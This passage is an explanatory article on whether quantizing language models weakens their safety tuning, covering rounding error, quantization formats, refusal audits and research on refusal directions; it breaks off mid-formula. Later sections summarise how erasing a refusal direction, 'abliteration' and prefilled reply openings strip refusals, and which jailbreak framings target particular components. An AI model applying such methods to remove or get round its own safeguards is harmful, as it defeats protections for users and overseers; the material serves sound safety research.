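# Why quantization can affect safety tuning more than general capability: rounding error and activation outliers

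## What does quantization change in a model, and what does safety tuning add?

Quantization stores a neural network's numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a small set of values. People quantize large language models, the systems behind chatbots, mainly because the models are big. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) lists Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open Meta model with about eight billion parameters, at 14.96 GiB when each number takes 16 bits. A popular 4-bit version needs less than a third of that space.

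Rounding does some damage, which people usually check for with standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Those tests mostly don't cover safety tuning, the part of training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Some researchers have found quantized models that score almost as well as the originals but refuse less often. Others have found no change in refusals, or an increase.

### Weights, activations and channels

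A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. It represents each token as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is matrix multiplication, y = Wx, where x is the input vector and y is the output vector.

The entries of W are the weights. Training sets them, and they then stay the same for every prompt. The entries of x and y are activations, which the model computes anew for each token. A channel is one coordinate of an activation vector, so channel 1,000 of x is its thousandth entry.

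### Rounding five weights

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the standard uniform quantizer as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

Here N is the number of bits and Δ is the step size, the distance between two neighbouring values the quantizer can represent. The maximum is over whichever group of weights shares a step size. The file stores the small integer round(w/Δ) for each weight and a single Δ for the group, and the software multiplies the two when the model runs.

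In a group of five invented weights whose largest magnitude is 0.80, the quantization step is 0.80/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits and 0.80/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits.

| Original | 8-bit value | Error | 4-bit value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0.33125 | 0.00125 | 0.3 | −0.03 |
| 0.12 | 0.11875 | −0.00125 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| 0.06 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| −0.02 | −0.01875 | 0.00125 | 0 | 0.02 |

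Every weight in the 8-bit copy is close to its original value. In the 4-bit copy, the smallest weight becomes zero, and 0.12 and 0.06 become the same number. The largest weight is unchanged in both copies because the step size is that weight divided by a whole number.

Removing one bit halves 2^(N−1) and so doubles Δ. (Some quantizers divide by 2^(N−1) − 1 instead, as Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *SmoothQuant*, do; a lost bit then slightly more than doubles the step.) A rounding error can be as large as half a step in either direction. If the errors fall evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, their mean is zero and their variance is

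(1/Δ) ∫ e² de, taken from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, = Δ²/12.

Doubling Δ therefore quadruples the noise variance, and going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies it by 256. For the five weights at 4 bits, the formula predicts a mean squared error of 0.00083. The actual value is 0.00066, which is fairly close for so few numbers. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) traces this approximation to work by Bennett in 1948 and states that it requires enough levels for the density of weights to be roughly flat from one level to the next. This assumption is safer with 256 levels than with 16.

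A rounding error in a weight matters only through its effect on the output. One output coordinate is a sum, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, so rounding errors e₁, e₂, … in the weights change it by e₁x₁ + e₂x₂ + …. If the rounding errors are independent and share one step size Δ, the variance of that sum is (Δ²/12)(x₁² + x₂² + …). Many small errors partly cancel, but a weight that multiplies a large activation contributes far more noise than its neighbours, even when its rounding error is no bigger.

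### How many numbers share one step size

The largest value in a group sets the step size, so a single large value makes the rounding coarser for the whole group. If the −0.80 in the example were −3.2, the 4-bit step would be 0.4 and the three smallest weights would all round to zero. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes this as central to the difficulty with 4-bit formats, especially because activations contain outliers, which are values far larger than the rest.

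The remedy is to let fewer numbers share a step. The coarsest choice is one scale per tensor, where a single Δ covers a whole matrix of what may be more than sixteen million weights. One scale per channel gives each row of W, which corresponds to one output coordinate, its own Δ. One scale per group is finer still, and a group is often 32 or 128 consecutive weights. Each scale also takes up space. A 16-bit scale shared by 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and a separate scale for every weight would cancel the space saved by quantizing.

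Activations can also have a separate scale for each token. A separate scale for each input channel would isolate the channels with large values, but Xiao and colleagues point out that fast integer multiplication on graphics processors cannot use such scales. The hardware can apply a scale for each token of the activations and each output channel of the weights after the multiplication.

### Which numbers get rounded

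Engineers can quantize a model's weights alone, its weights together with its activations, or its KV cache. Most people who run a model on their own machine use weight-only quantization, such as W4A16, which means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. This method rounds the weights once, before anyone uses the model, so the error in the weights is the same for every prompt.

Rounding the activations as well (W8A8, or the more aggressive W4A4) lets the processor do the multiplication itself in low precision, which speeds up the handling of long prompts and many simultaneous users. It adds a second source of error, one that depends on the input. Write E for the error in the weights and e for the error in the activations. Then

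(W + E)(x + e) − Wx = Ex + We + Ee.

Weight-only quantization leaves just the first term.

In the attention step, a model compares the current token with earlier ones. It stores two vectors for each earlier token, a key and a value, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users, and for long contexts it can take up more memory than the weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) rounds only this cache and leaves the weights at 16 bits, so any change in refusal in its experiments cannot be due to rounding having erased something from the weights.

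### Methods and formats

Nearly all quantized models in circulation are made by post-training quantization (PTQ), which rounds a finished model without further training. The alternative, quantization-aware training (QAT), exposes the model to rounding during training and takes far more compute. One original model can have dozens of quantized copies, or builds, each with its own method and format.

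The simplest PTQ method, round-to-nearest, only applies the formula above to each weight. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) rounds a layer's weights in sequence and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for the errors already made. It uses a small sample of text, called the calibration data, to estimate which errors matter. AWQ (Lin and colleagues) uses calibration data to find the channels with large activations, then scales up the weights attached to them before rounding so that those weights lose less precision.

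The other names that come up often belong to storage formats. Q4_K_M is a format of llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, and packs weights into blocks of 256 with smaller groups inside, each with its own scale and offset. (Kurt puts it at about 4.5 bits per weight, though the file size in the same study works out nearer 4.9.)

FP8 stores each number as an 8-bit floating-point value, with some bits for the exponent and some for the digits, so the gaps between neighbouring values widen as the values grow. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (2022) recommends E4M3, the variant with four exponent bits and three digit bits, for weights and activations. MXFP4 is a similar format that uses 4 bits. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (Egiazarian, Panferov and colleagues, 2025) describes blocks of 32 values that share one scale,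 which must be a power of two, for a total of 4.25 bits per value. The uniform formula is only a guide for both formats because their steps vary in size.

### What safety tuning adds

The first and longest round of training produces a base model, which continues text. If asked how to make a weapon, it may well respond with the kind of text a manual would contain. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and safety tuning is the part that teaches it to refuse such requests. In the simplest form, which is supervised, developers train the model to imitate suitable refusals to harmful prompts.

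Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) goes further. People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements as a score r(x, y) for a reply y to a prompt x. Training then adjusts the language model to write replies that score well, but with a penalty for drifting away from where it started. In symbols, it maximizes the average of

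r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the model under training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model at the start, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The number β sets the price of drifting. Without the penalty, a model tends to discover replies that fool the reward model and read badly.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches a similar end without a separate reward model. It works straight from the pairs, with y⁺ the preferred reply and y⁻ the rejected one, and minimizes

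−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻) ] ),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the model makes the preferred reply more likely, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one. The frozen copy π₀ appears here too, so the closeness penalty is built into the loss.

The penalty increases as the tuned model's replies diverge from the starting model's. Suppose the starting model begins its reply to a harmful prompt with a refusal half the time, and the tuned model does so 99% of the time. If only that choice counts, the divergence is 0.99·ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01·ln(0.01/0.5), or about 0.64. On a prompt about cooking, where the two models behave identically, it is zero. In principle, the tuned model can therefore satisfy both parts of the objective with the least penalty by changing its replies a great deal on harmful prompts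 and leaving all others unchanged. The penalty does not directly limit how far the weights move from their values in the base model, so researchers have to measure this difference, known as the post-training delta.

### How researchers score refusal and ability

The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model declines. The attack success rate is the share that get a harmful answer, often after someone has reworded the prompts to get around the model's training. The two don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can also reply with nonsense.

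A simple way to identify refusals is to search replies for phrases such as "I cannot", but most recent studies use a judge model, a second language model that classifies each reply. Xu and colleagues used a judge called WildGuard, which agreed with another judge, Llama-Guard-3, on 93% of replies. Their main measure takes the prompts that the 16-bit model refused and calculates the fraction that the quantized model answers.

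The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate at which a model fulfills unsafe requests. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on SORRYBench, a collection of such requests. The unquantized model fulfilled 14.67% of them according to one judge, and 35.92% according to a different judge in another experiment that used a different selection of the prompts. They attribute the discrepancy to the judges. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and it is safer to compare an original model with its quantized version under the same judge.

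Incoherent replies need to be measured separately from compliance. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 4-bit weights raised the fulfilment rate on SORRYBench from 56.67% to 77.56%, but a good part of the recorded compliance may have been incoherent output from a model too damaged to refuse. Agnihotri and colleagues flagged a reply as incoherent when more than 30% of its three-word sequences were repeats, and the share of flagged replies rose from 3% to 42%.

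General ability has two standard measures. Perplexity tests how well a model predicts a reference text, usually pages from Wikipedia. If the model gives the actual tokens the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · (ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) ),

and a value of 7 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the share of test questions that a model gets right. For multiple-choice tests the evaluator often just compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, so the model never writes a word.

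A good 4-bit build loses very little by these measures. Kurt measured a perplexity of 7.56 for the Q4_K_M build of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 7.32 for the 16-bit model. Their averages over five benchmarks were 69.15 and 69.47, a difference that means little given that one 5-bit build scored slightly higher than the 16-bit model. The most heavily compressed 3-bit build was clearly worse, with a perplexity of 8.96 and an average of 65.49.

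Comparing these scores with a refusal rate can mislead, because refusal appears only when a model writes a reply. Quantization can hurt writing more than choosing among fixed options, whatever the subject. In the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 4-bit weights lowered the score on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias, by 2.6 points, and the score on HumanEval, which requires writing working code, by 32 points. A fair test of whether quantization hurts refusal more than general capability would compare refusal with other abilities that require writing.

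Even so, these measures can easily miss a loss. "Refusal is a behavior, not a likelihood," as Xu and colleagues put it, and a model can predict Wikipedia as well as before while answering a request that it used to decline. The formula for Q(w) does not depend on what a weight does, and every weight in a group gets the same step, whether the model uses it for arithmetic or for refusing to give a bomb recipe. The formula alone therefore does not explain why an error spread over all the weights might show up in refusal before it shows up in a benchmark.

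## Does quantization weaken refusal more than general ability?

Some reported cases of a quantized model keeping its quality scores but refusing less often hold up under scrutiny, but it is much less clear that they are typical. One audit found that refusal dropped sharply in most of its 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds, while another found that AWQ left most models about as safe as before or a little safer.

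### Builds that pass quality tests and refuse less

People who deploy quantized models often check that the replies are still good and assume that the models are still safe too. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested this assumption on six open models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters: two sizes of Llama 3.2, two of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B and phi-2. The audit covered llama.cpp formats from 16 bits down to Q2_K, the most heavily compressed, along with five AWQ and six GPTQ builds at 4 bits. It compared 45 quantized builds with a baseline, which was the 16-bit model or, if that was unavailable, the most precise build available.

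Kadadekar measured quality mainly with BERTScore, which uses another model's vectors to compare the meaning of a reply with that of a reference text. For safety, Kadadekar used harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, jailbreak attempts, and tests of truthfulness and social bias. A build counted as a "hidden danger" if quality fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine builds met this definition, and a tenth (Mistral-7B in Q2_K) just missed it.

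| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Mistral-7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
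| phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

The two largest losses are the least convincing. Rounding a one-billion-parameter model's weights to 4 bits should not improve its writing, yet its quality score rose 8 points. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, a longer report on the same data, attributes the gain to degenerate output, in which replies became more repetitive while their surface scores rose. Because the quality measure did not detect this breakdown, these builds can't show that refusal fell while quality held. The phi-2 build may have the same problem. In any case, phi-2 is an odd test of safety tuning because Microsoft released it without RLHF.

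The Llama-3.2-3B builds are harder to dismiss. BERTScore barely moved, and refusal fell by more than 20 points under both AWQ and GPTQ.

The refusal figures in the table appear to come from phrase matching. Kadadekar also had a judge model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, label the replies, and the changes were smaller by its labels. The largest change in refusal for each format was then 56.8 points for AWQ, 51.4 for GPTQ, 16.4 for Q2_K, 8.2 for Q3_K_S and 2.7 for Q4_K_M. The Llama-3.2-1B build in Q3_K_S would drop off the list, since it would no longer reach the 10-point threshold. All ten falls in the table are whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests 220 prompts per build. If so, the largest change under Q4_K_M amounts to six replies.

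A second judge supports the broader result. Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, relabelled 11,470 of the replies and agreed with Gemma on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten builds changed category. (Measurements inside the models, by contrast, did not separate the dangerous builds from the others.)

Q4_K_M did far better than AWQ and GPTQ. People call all three 4-bit formats, but Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 134 v3* puts Q4_K_M at 4.85 bits per weight and the other two at about 4. One of the six Q4_K_M builds still failed Kadadekar's wider set of safety checks.

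Kadadekar also calculated how quality and safety scores correlated across the formats within each model. For all 36 pairs of measures, the correlation was positive in at least one model and negative in at least one other. If quality and safety were unrelated, and each of the six models had an even chance of a positive or negative correlation, all six would have the same sign only 2 times in 64. Unrelated measures would therefore normally produce mixed signs, and so would very noisy ones. The mixed signs are a good reason not to use a quality score in place of a refusal test, but they don't show that refusal falls faster than quality.

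### Audits in which most 4-bit builds hold up

Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, reached a much less alarming conclusion. They ran nine models from six families in 16-bit, 8-bit GPTQ and 4-bit AWQ versions. They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most probable one. A panel of six judge models scored about 322,000 replies, roughly 2,000 for each combination of model, precision and temperature.

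At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed level or fell in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety of the nine before quantization and whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Prasad and Pal were more concerned about temperature than about quantization. At the highest temperature, their measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% in vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate had changed only modestly. Quantization and temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects.

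In the broadest of these audits, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) assessed 66 quantized variants of four models, using four PTQ methods and two kinds of QAT. They found that either approach can weaken safety and that no method was best in every case. An earlier version of the paper covers 24 settings on two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For that version, they wrote a test of 1,067 difficult questions, called OpenSafetyMini, and collected 21,328 human ratings of the answers, which agreed well with a judge model's ratings.

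In these tests, 4-bit quantization caused little loss of safety overall, but the best method depended on the model. QUIK, which rounds activations as well as weights, did best on Llama and worst on Mistral. AWQ did best on Mistral but noticeably lowered Llama's safety on OpenSafetyMini. At 2 bits the losses were larger, especially for Llama, and AQLM, which encodes several weights together, preserved safety better than QuIP#.

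The study also tested the models on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, and the 4-bit builds scored higher on average than the 16-bit originals. This result has little bearing on refusal, because a model can evidently pick the safe option from a list and still write the unsafe one when asked. An "abliterated" Llama, a copy with its tendency to refuse removed, scored about the same as the ordinary model on SafetyBench but had the lowest safety score on OpenSafetyMini, where models write their answers.

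Studies have disagreed about this before. In 2024, Hong and colleagues found that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserves or even improves a model's trustworthiness, according to the summary in *Silent Alarm* (2026). But *Assessing Safety Risks and Quantization-aware Safety Patching for Quantized Large Language Models* reports enough damage from mainstream quantizers to justify a repair method, Q-resafe.

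### Why two audits of AWQ disagree

Kadadekar found three hidden dangers among five AWQ builds, while Prasad and Pal found only one clear deterioration among nine. Both studies used 4-bit AWQ, so the choice of method can't explain the difference.

Kadadekar's rule is based on refusals, whereas Prasad and Pal counted successful attacks, which may partly explain why their results differ. Suppose a model refused every harmful prompt before quantization and now produces repetitive nonsense on half of them. Its refusal rate has fallen by 50 points, but its attack success rate hasn't changed because the nonsense isn't harmful. If another model gave some harmful answers before quantization and nonsense replaced them, its attack success rate would fall. This could be what happened with the repetitive Llama-3.2-1B builds, and scoring the same replies both ways would test it.

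The conversion itself can also go wrong. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) excluded the GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B from every analysis because it predicted text so badly. The paper's loss measure rose by 9.335 for that build, but by only 0.080 for an AWQ build of the same model. GPTQ worked well on another model, where the loss measure rose by 0.043. With only five or six builds per method, a few bad conversions could change the conclusion about a method.

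Differences in software could also account for some of the gap between Q4_K_M and the other 4-bit builds. Kadadekar ran the llama.cpp formats through a program called Ollama, but used separate packages for the AWQ and GPTQ builds. Programs differ in how they wrap a user's prompt before passing it to the model, and a chat model may refuse less just because the wrapping is unfamiliar. Software differences would not explain why Llama-3.2-1B lost three times as much refusal as Llama-3.2-3B under the same two methods.

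### Refusal and accuracy have no common scale

Even with sound builds and good judges, saying that quantization weakens refusal more than general ability requires a unit for comparing the two losses. The Qwen3-4B results from Agnihotri and colleagues show why. They gave 300 prompts from each collection to the 16-bit model and its quantized builds, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the written replies.

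| Share of prompts (%) | 16-bit | AWQ | Plain 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user requests answered well (WildChat) | 66.00 | 62.33 | 57.67 |
| Explicit instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.33 | 77.67 | 82.33 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled (SORRYBench) | 14.67 | 11.00 | 19.00 |
| Deceptive requests carried out (DeceptionBench) | 42.67 | 45.33 | 53.67 |

We can compare how the plain 4-bit build handles unsafe and ordinary requests. A reply to an unsafe request counts as good if it does not fulfil the request, and a reply to an ordinary request counts as good if it satisfies the judge.

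| Way of measuring the loss | Unsafe requests | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in good replies, in points | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Share of the original good replies lost | 5% | 13% |
| Growth in bad replies | 30% | 25% |
| Fall in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)) | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Ordinary helpfulness suffered nearly twice as much as safety by the first measure, and about two and a half times as much by the second. Safety suffered slightly more when measured by growth in bad replies, because the original model gave so few unsafe answers that a small rise is proportionally large. The two losses are nearly equal in log-odds. No single scale is correct. The 30% will matter to someone worried about harmful answers, but someone asking which ability rounding damages more might prefer the log-odds.

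The numbers are also small. The model fulfilled 57 of 300 unsafe requests, up from 44. If the two sets of replies were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 3 points, so the 4.3-point rise could easily be chance. The 11-point rise in deceptive replies is harder to attribute to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that DeceptionBench is more sensitive because its requests are subtler and sometimes deliberately ambiguous. The answer for the same build would therefore depend on whether DeceptionBench or SORRYBench was used to measure safety.

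Comparing safety loss with quality loss is even less reliable when the two are expressed as a ratio. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 138-143* states that safety degrades 13.9 times faster than quality under Q3_K_S. That ratio depends on the units of both scores and grows without limit as the quality change approaches zero. BERTScore did not change in Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-3B, so the ratio would be infinite, even though refusal fell less in that build than in several others.

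### What net rates hide

The change in a refusal rate can understate how many decisions quantization changes, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Let a be the share of harmful prompts that the original model refuses and the quantized one answers, and b the share that the original answers and the quantized one refuses. The refusal rate changes by b − a, but the decision changes on a + b of the prompts. If a and b are both 8%, the refusal rate is unchanged even though 16% of the decisions are different.

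Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found this pattern in tests of social bias on 50 quantized models. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall bias score. They did not test refusal, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an attack success rate too, so a stable rate like the one Prasad and Pal report does not show how many individual decisions changed.

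Counting only a creates a different bias. Random changes push a above zero even when gains and losses balance, so it does not measure the net loss of refusal and cannot be fairly compared with a net change in benchmark accuracy. Using this one-sided measure, Xu and colleagues found that quantizing only the KV cache removed 15.2% of Mistral-7B's refusals while raising perplexity by just 3%. The measure suits their purpose, since an operator wants to know which refusals have disappeared.

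Some of that random change has nothing to do with quantization. *The Instability of Safety*, a 2025 study, tested 876 prompts on four models under different random seeds and temperatures. Llama 3.1 8B's decision about whether to refuse flipped on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.0. Changing the number of prompts that a processor handles at once can also flip decisions, although Chimeraforge found that this affected only 0.6% of safety decisions. A flip count for a quantized model therefore needs to be compared with the count from running the original model twice under the same settings.

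### Judges and broken replies

A judge that makes the same mistakes on both builds tends to shrink a real difference. If the true refusal rate is R, the judge recognizes a share s of refusals, and it mistakes a share f of other replies for refusals, then the measured rate is

m = sR + f(1 − R).

When R changes by ΔR, m changes by (s − f)ΔR, which is smaller than ΔR for any imperfect judge that is better than guessing. This error is fairly benign, but a more serious one occurs if quantization changes s. If the model refuses just as often but in different words, a phrase list will recognize fewer of the refusals, and m will fall even though R is unchanged.

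This seems to have happened in phi-2. For its GPTQ build, phrase matching found refusals in 3.2% of replies, while the judge found them in 41.9%, according to Chimeraforge. If the judge was right and every phrase match was a real refusal, the phrase list caught about one refusal in thirteen. In Kadadekar's audit, the builds that lost the most refusals also began their remaining refusals in more varied ways, which a fixed list of phrases would handle badly. Even in Q4_K_M, a mild format, phrase matching and the judge differed by 65 points for Mistral-7B.

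Two language models used as judges tend to agree more with each other than with simpler tools. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kadadekar's two judges had a kappa of 0.873. Chimeraforge's *Conclusive Report 134-137* gives a kappa of 0.147 overall between automated safety classifiers and language-model judges, and 0.013 on AdvBench, which is almost no agreement beyond chance. Two judges can still make the same mistakes, and Kadadekar says this is likely for replies that attach a disclaimer to harmful content.

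Incoherent replies can make a model look either less safe or safer than it is. A judge may score them as compliance because they contain no refusal, as probably happened with Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits, or as safe because they contain no usable harmful content. In *The Instability of Safety*, compliance was lowest, at 3.0%, at the highest temperature tested, possibly because the replies had become too incoherent to be useful. A count of incoherent replies would make it easier to interpret Kadadekar's falls in refusal and the results for the seven models that held steady or improved under AWQ in Prasad and Pal's audit.

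### General ability is uneven too

General ability also covers many skills that quantization can affect differently, but the comparison treats it as one quantity that stays stable while refusal falls. Agnihotri and colleagues found that plain 4-bit rounding weakened some of Qwen3-1.7B's skills much more than others.

| Task | 16-bit score (%) | 4-bit score (%) | Share of original score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
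| Writing code (HumanEval) | 41.46 | 9.15 | 78% |
| Solving maths problems (MGSM) | 13.20 | 5.60 | 58% |
| Declining unsafe requests (SORRYBench) | 43.33 | 22.44 | 48% |
| Hard general questions (MMLU-Pro) | 42.56 | 23.24 | 45% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 31.03 | 25.89 | 17% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 45.89 | 48.84 | none |

Declining unsafe requests is in the middle of this list, so safety looks fragile compared with TruthfulQA and fairly robust compared with HumanEval. The SORRYBench row counts any unfulfilled request as declined, and many of the 4-bit model's replies to that test were incoherent, so the exact figure is not very reliable. But the same model got so much worse at coding and maths that there is no sign quantization damaged safety in particular.

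Maths and code are more vulnerable to rounding error than multiple-choice tests because a long solution has many steps, and one wrong step can ruin the answer. If rounding spoils only 1% of steps, a 50-step solution avoids error with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Perplexity and multiple-choice scores would miss this loss for much the same reason that they miss a loss of refusal.

Two measures of the same ability can disagree. Kharinaev and colleagues tested factual accuracy with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. For Mistral under QUIK, the score on a rule-based check of the answers fell from 0.718 to 0.519, while an automatic score of factual consistency fell only from 0.549 to 0.537. Removing refusal from Llama by abliteration also lowered its score on the rule-based check, from 0.684 to 0.587, a larger drop than in any of the 2-bit or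 4-bit versions of the same model. Refusal and factual accuracy may depend on some of the same parts of the model, or the procedure that removed refusal may have damaged the model in other ways.

In "Scaling Laws for Precision" (2024), Kumar and colleagues found that, among models of the same size, post-training quantization does more damage to those trained on more text. Small recent models tend to be trained on a lot of text, and they appear most often in refusal audits. A drop in refusal in one of them may therefore be part of a wider decline that the chosen quality test does not measure.

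### Which form of the claim survives

Refusal and ability can be compared without a common scale if a build's refusal has clearly fallen and its ability has not changed beyond measurement error. The Llama-3.2-3B builds come close to this, as their BERTScores changed by less than a point while refusal fell by more than 20 points. The AWQ build of Llama-3.1-8B in Kharinaev and colleagues' tests also comes close. It lost safety on OpenSafetyMini, while its two HotpotQA scores moved by about 0.01 in opposite directions. Neither comparison includes long-form maths or code, so "ability" here covers only similarity to reference texts or factual question answering.

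Quantization may also do the opposite and weaken general ability more than refusal. Under AWQ, Qwen3-4B followed instructions 5.7 percentage points less often and fulfilled unsafe requests 3.7 points less often. With 300 prompts per test, either change could be due to chance, but the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if quantization generally weakened refusal first.

The evidence therefore suggests that in some open models of up to about 8 billion parameters, some 4-bit and lower-bit builds lose a substantial share of their refusals with little change in common quality scores. It does not support the claim that 4-bit weight quantization usually weakens refusal more than general ability. Most of Prasad and Pal's AWQ builds and nearly all of Kadadekar's Q4_K_M builds kept their safety, and an explanation has to account for these builds as well as the failures.

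## In what ways is safety tuning narrow?

Some quantized models keep their benchmark scores but refuse less. A common explanation is that safety tuning is narrow, so a small disturbance can break it and leave the rest of the model working. Researchers use "narrow" for at least four properties. Refusal might depend on a few directions in activation space, on the first few tokens of a reply, or on a small share of the weights. Post-training might also change the weights only slightly. The evidence for each property is different, and a model can have one without the others.

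### Few directions in activation space

In Llama-2-7B, an older Meta model, each token's activations in a layer form a vector of 4,096 numbers. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in such spaces that separates requests a model refuses from requests it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded its activations just before the reply began. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

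r = (mean of x over harmful prompts) − (mean of x over harmless prompts),

where x is the activation vector at one layer and one token position. Every combination of layer and position gives a candidate, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on other prompts while changing little else.

In 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, erasing this direction, r, from the activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Erasing it means replacing each activation x with x − r̂(r̂·x), where r̂ is r scaled to length 1, which leaves the components perpendicular to r unchanged. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths changed by at most 1.5 points. So a model can lose most of its refusals while keeping nearly all of its general ability, at least when someone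 targets the right direction.

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say the direction could just as easily represent "harm" or "danger" as refusal. Averaging over harmful and harmless prompts mixes recognizing a harmful request with deciding to decline it. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead averages over prompts the model refused and prompts it did not. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, and that a jailbroken model could still represent a request as harmful while answering it.

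Erasing a single direction is also not always enough to stop a model from refusing. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 70B to erase the direction, attacks succeeded on 62.9% of requests without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's message), but on only 4.4% with it.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, found several directions. They took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already safety-tuned, and trained it further to refuse jailbreak attempts, using supervised examples in one experiment and DPO in another. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to those after it, and split the map into perpendicular components, ordered by size.

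Removing the dominant component from a late layer eliminated the tuned model's ability to refuse. Smaller components responded to particular styles of jailbreak. One responded to words such as "imagine" and "fictional". Another responded to prompts that combine an imaginary scenario with an instruction to start the reply cheerfully, and removing it made the model vulnerable to that kind of attack, though it still refused others.

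The number of components needed to describe the change also varied by layer. When the model was trained on supervised examples, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number peaked around layer 20. Pan and colleagues expect more varied training data to produce more directions. Their method captures only what the extra training added, so it would miss anything the model already relied on to recognize harm.

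*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and for tasks the model can't do. Each category has its own direction, but pushing activations along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The evidence therefore favors a few refusal directions over a single one, and even a few dozen would be a tiny part of a 4,096-dimensional space.

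### Few tokens at the start of a reply

Safety tuning may also be narrow in that it mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave the chat and base versions of Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B 330 harmful requests, each with a prewritten harmful answer. At each token of the answer, they measured the KL divergence between the two versions' next-token predictions. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so a chat model already partway through a harmful answer continues it much as the base model would.

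The opening words have a large effect on the rest of a reply. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned from ordinary text that an apology of this sort rarely leads into instructions. Safety tuning can therefore get most of the way by making such openings likely. If h is a harmful answer and h₁ is its first token, then

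π(h | x) = π(h₁ | x) · π(rest of h | x, h₁),

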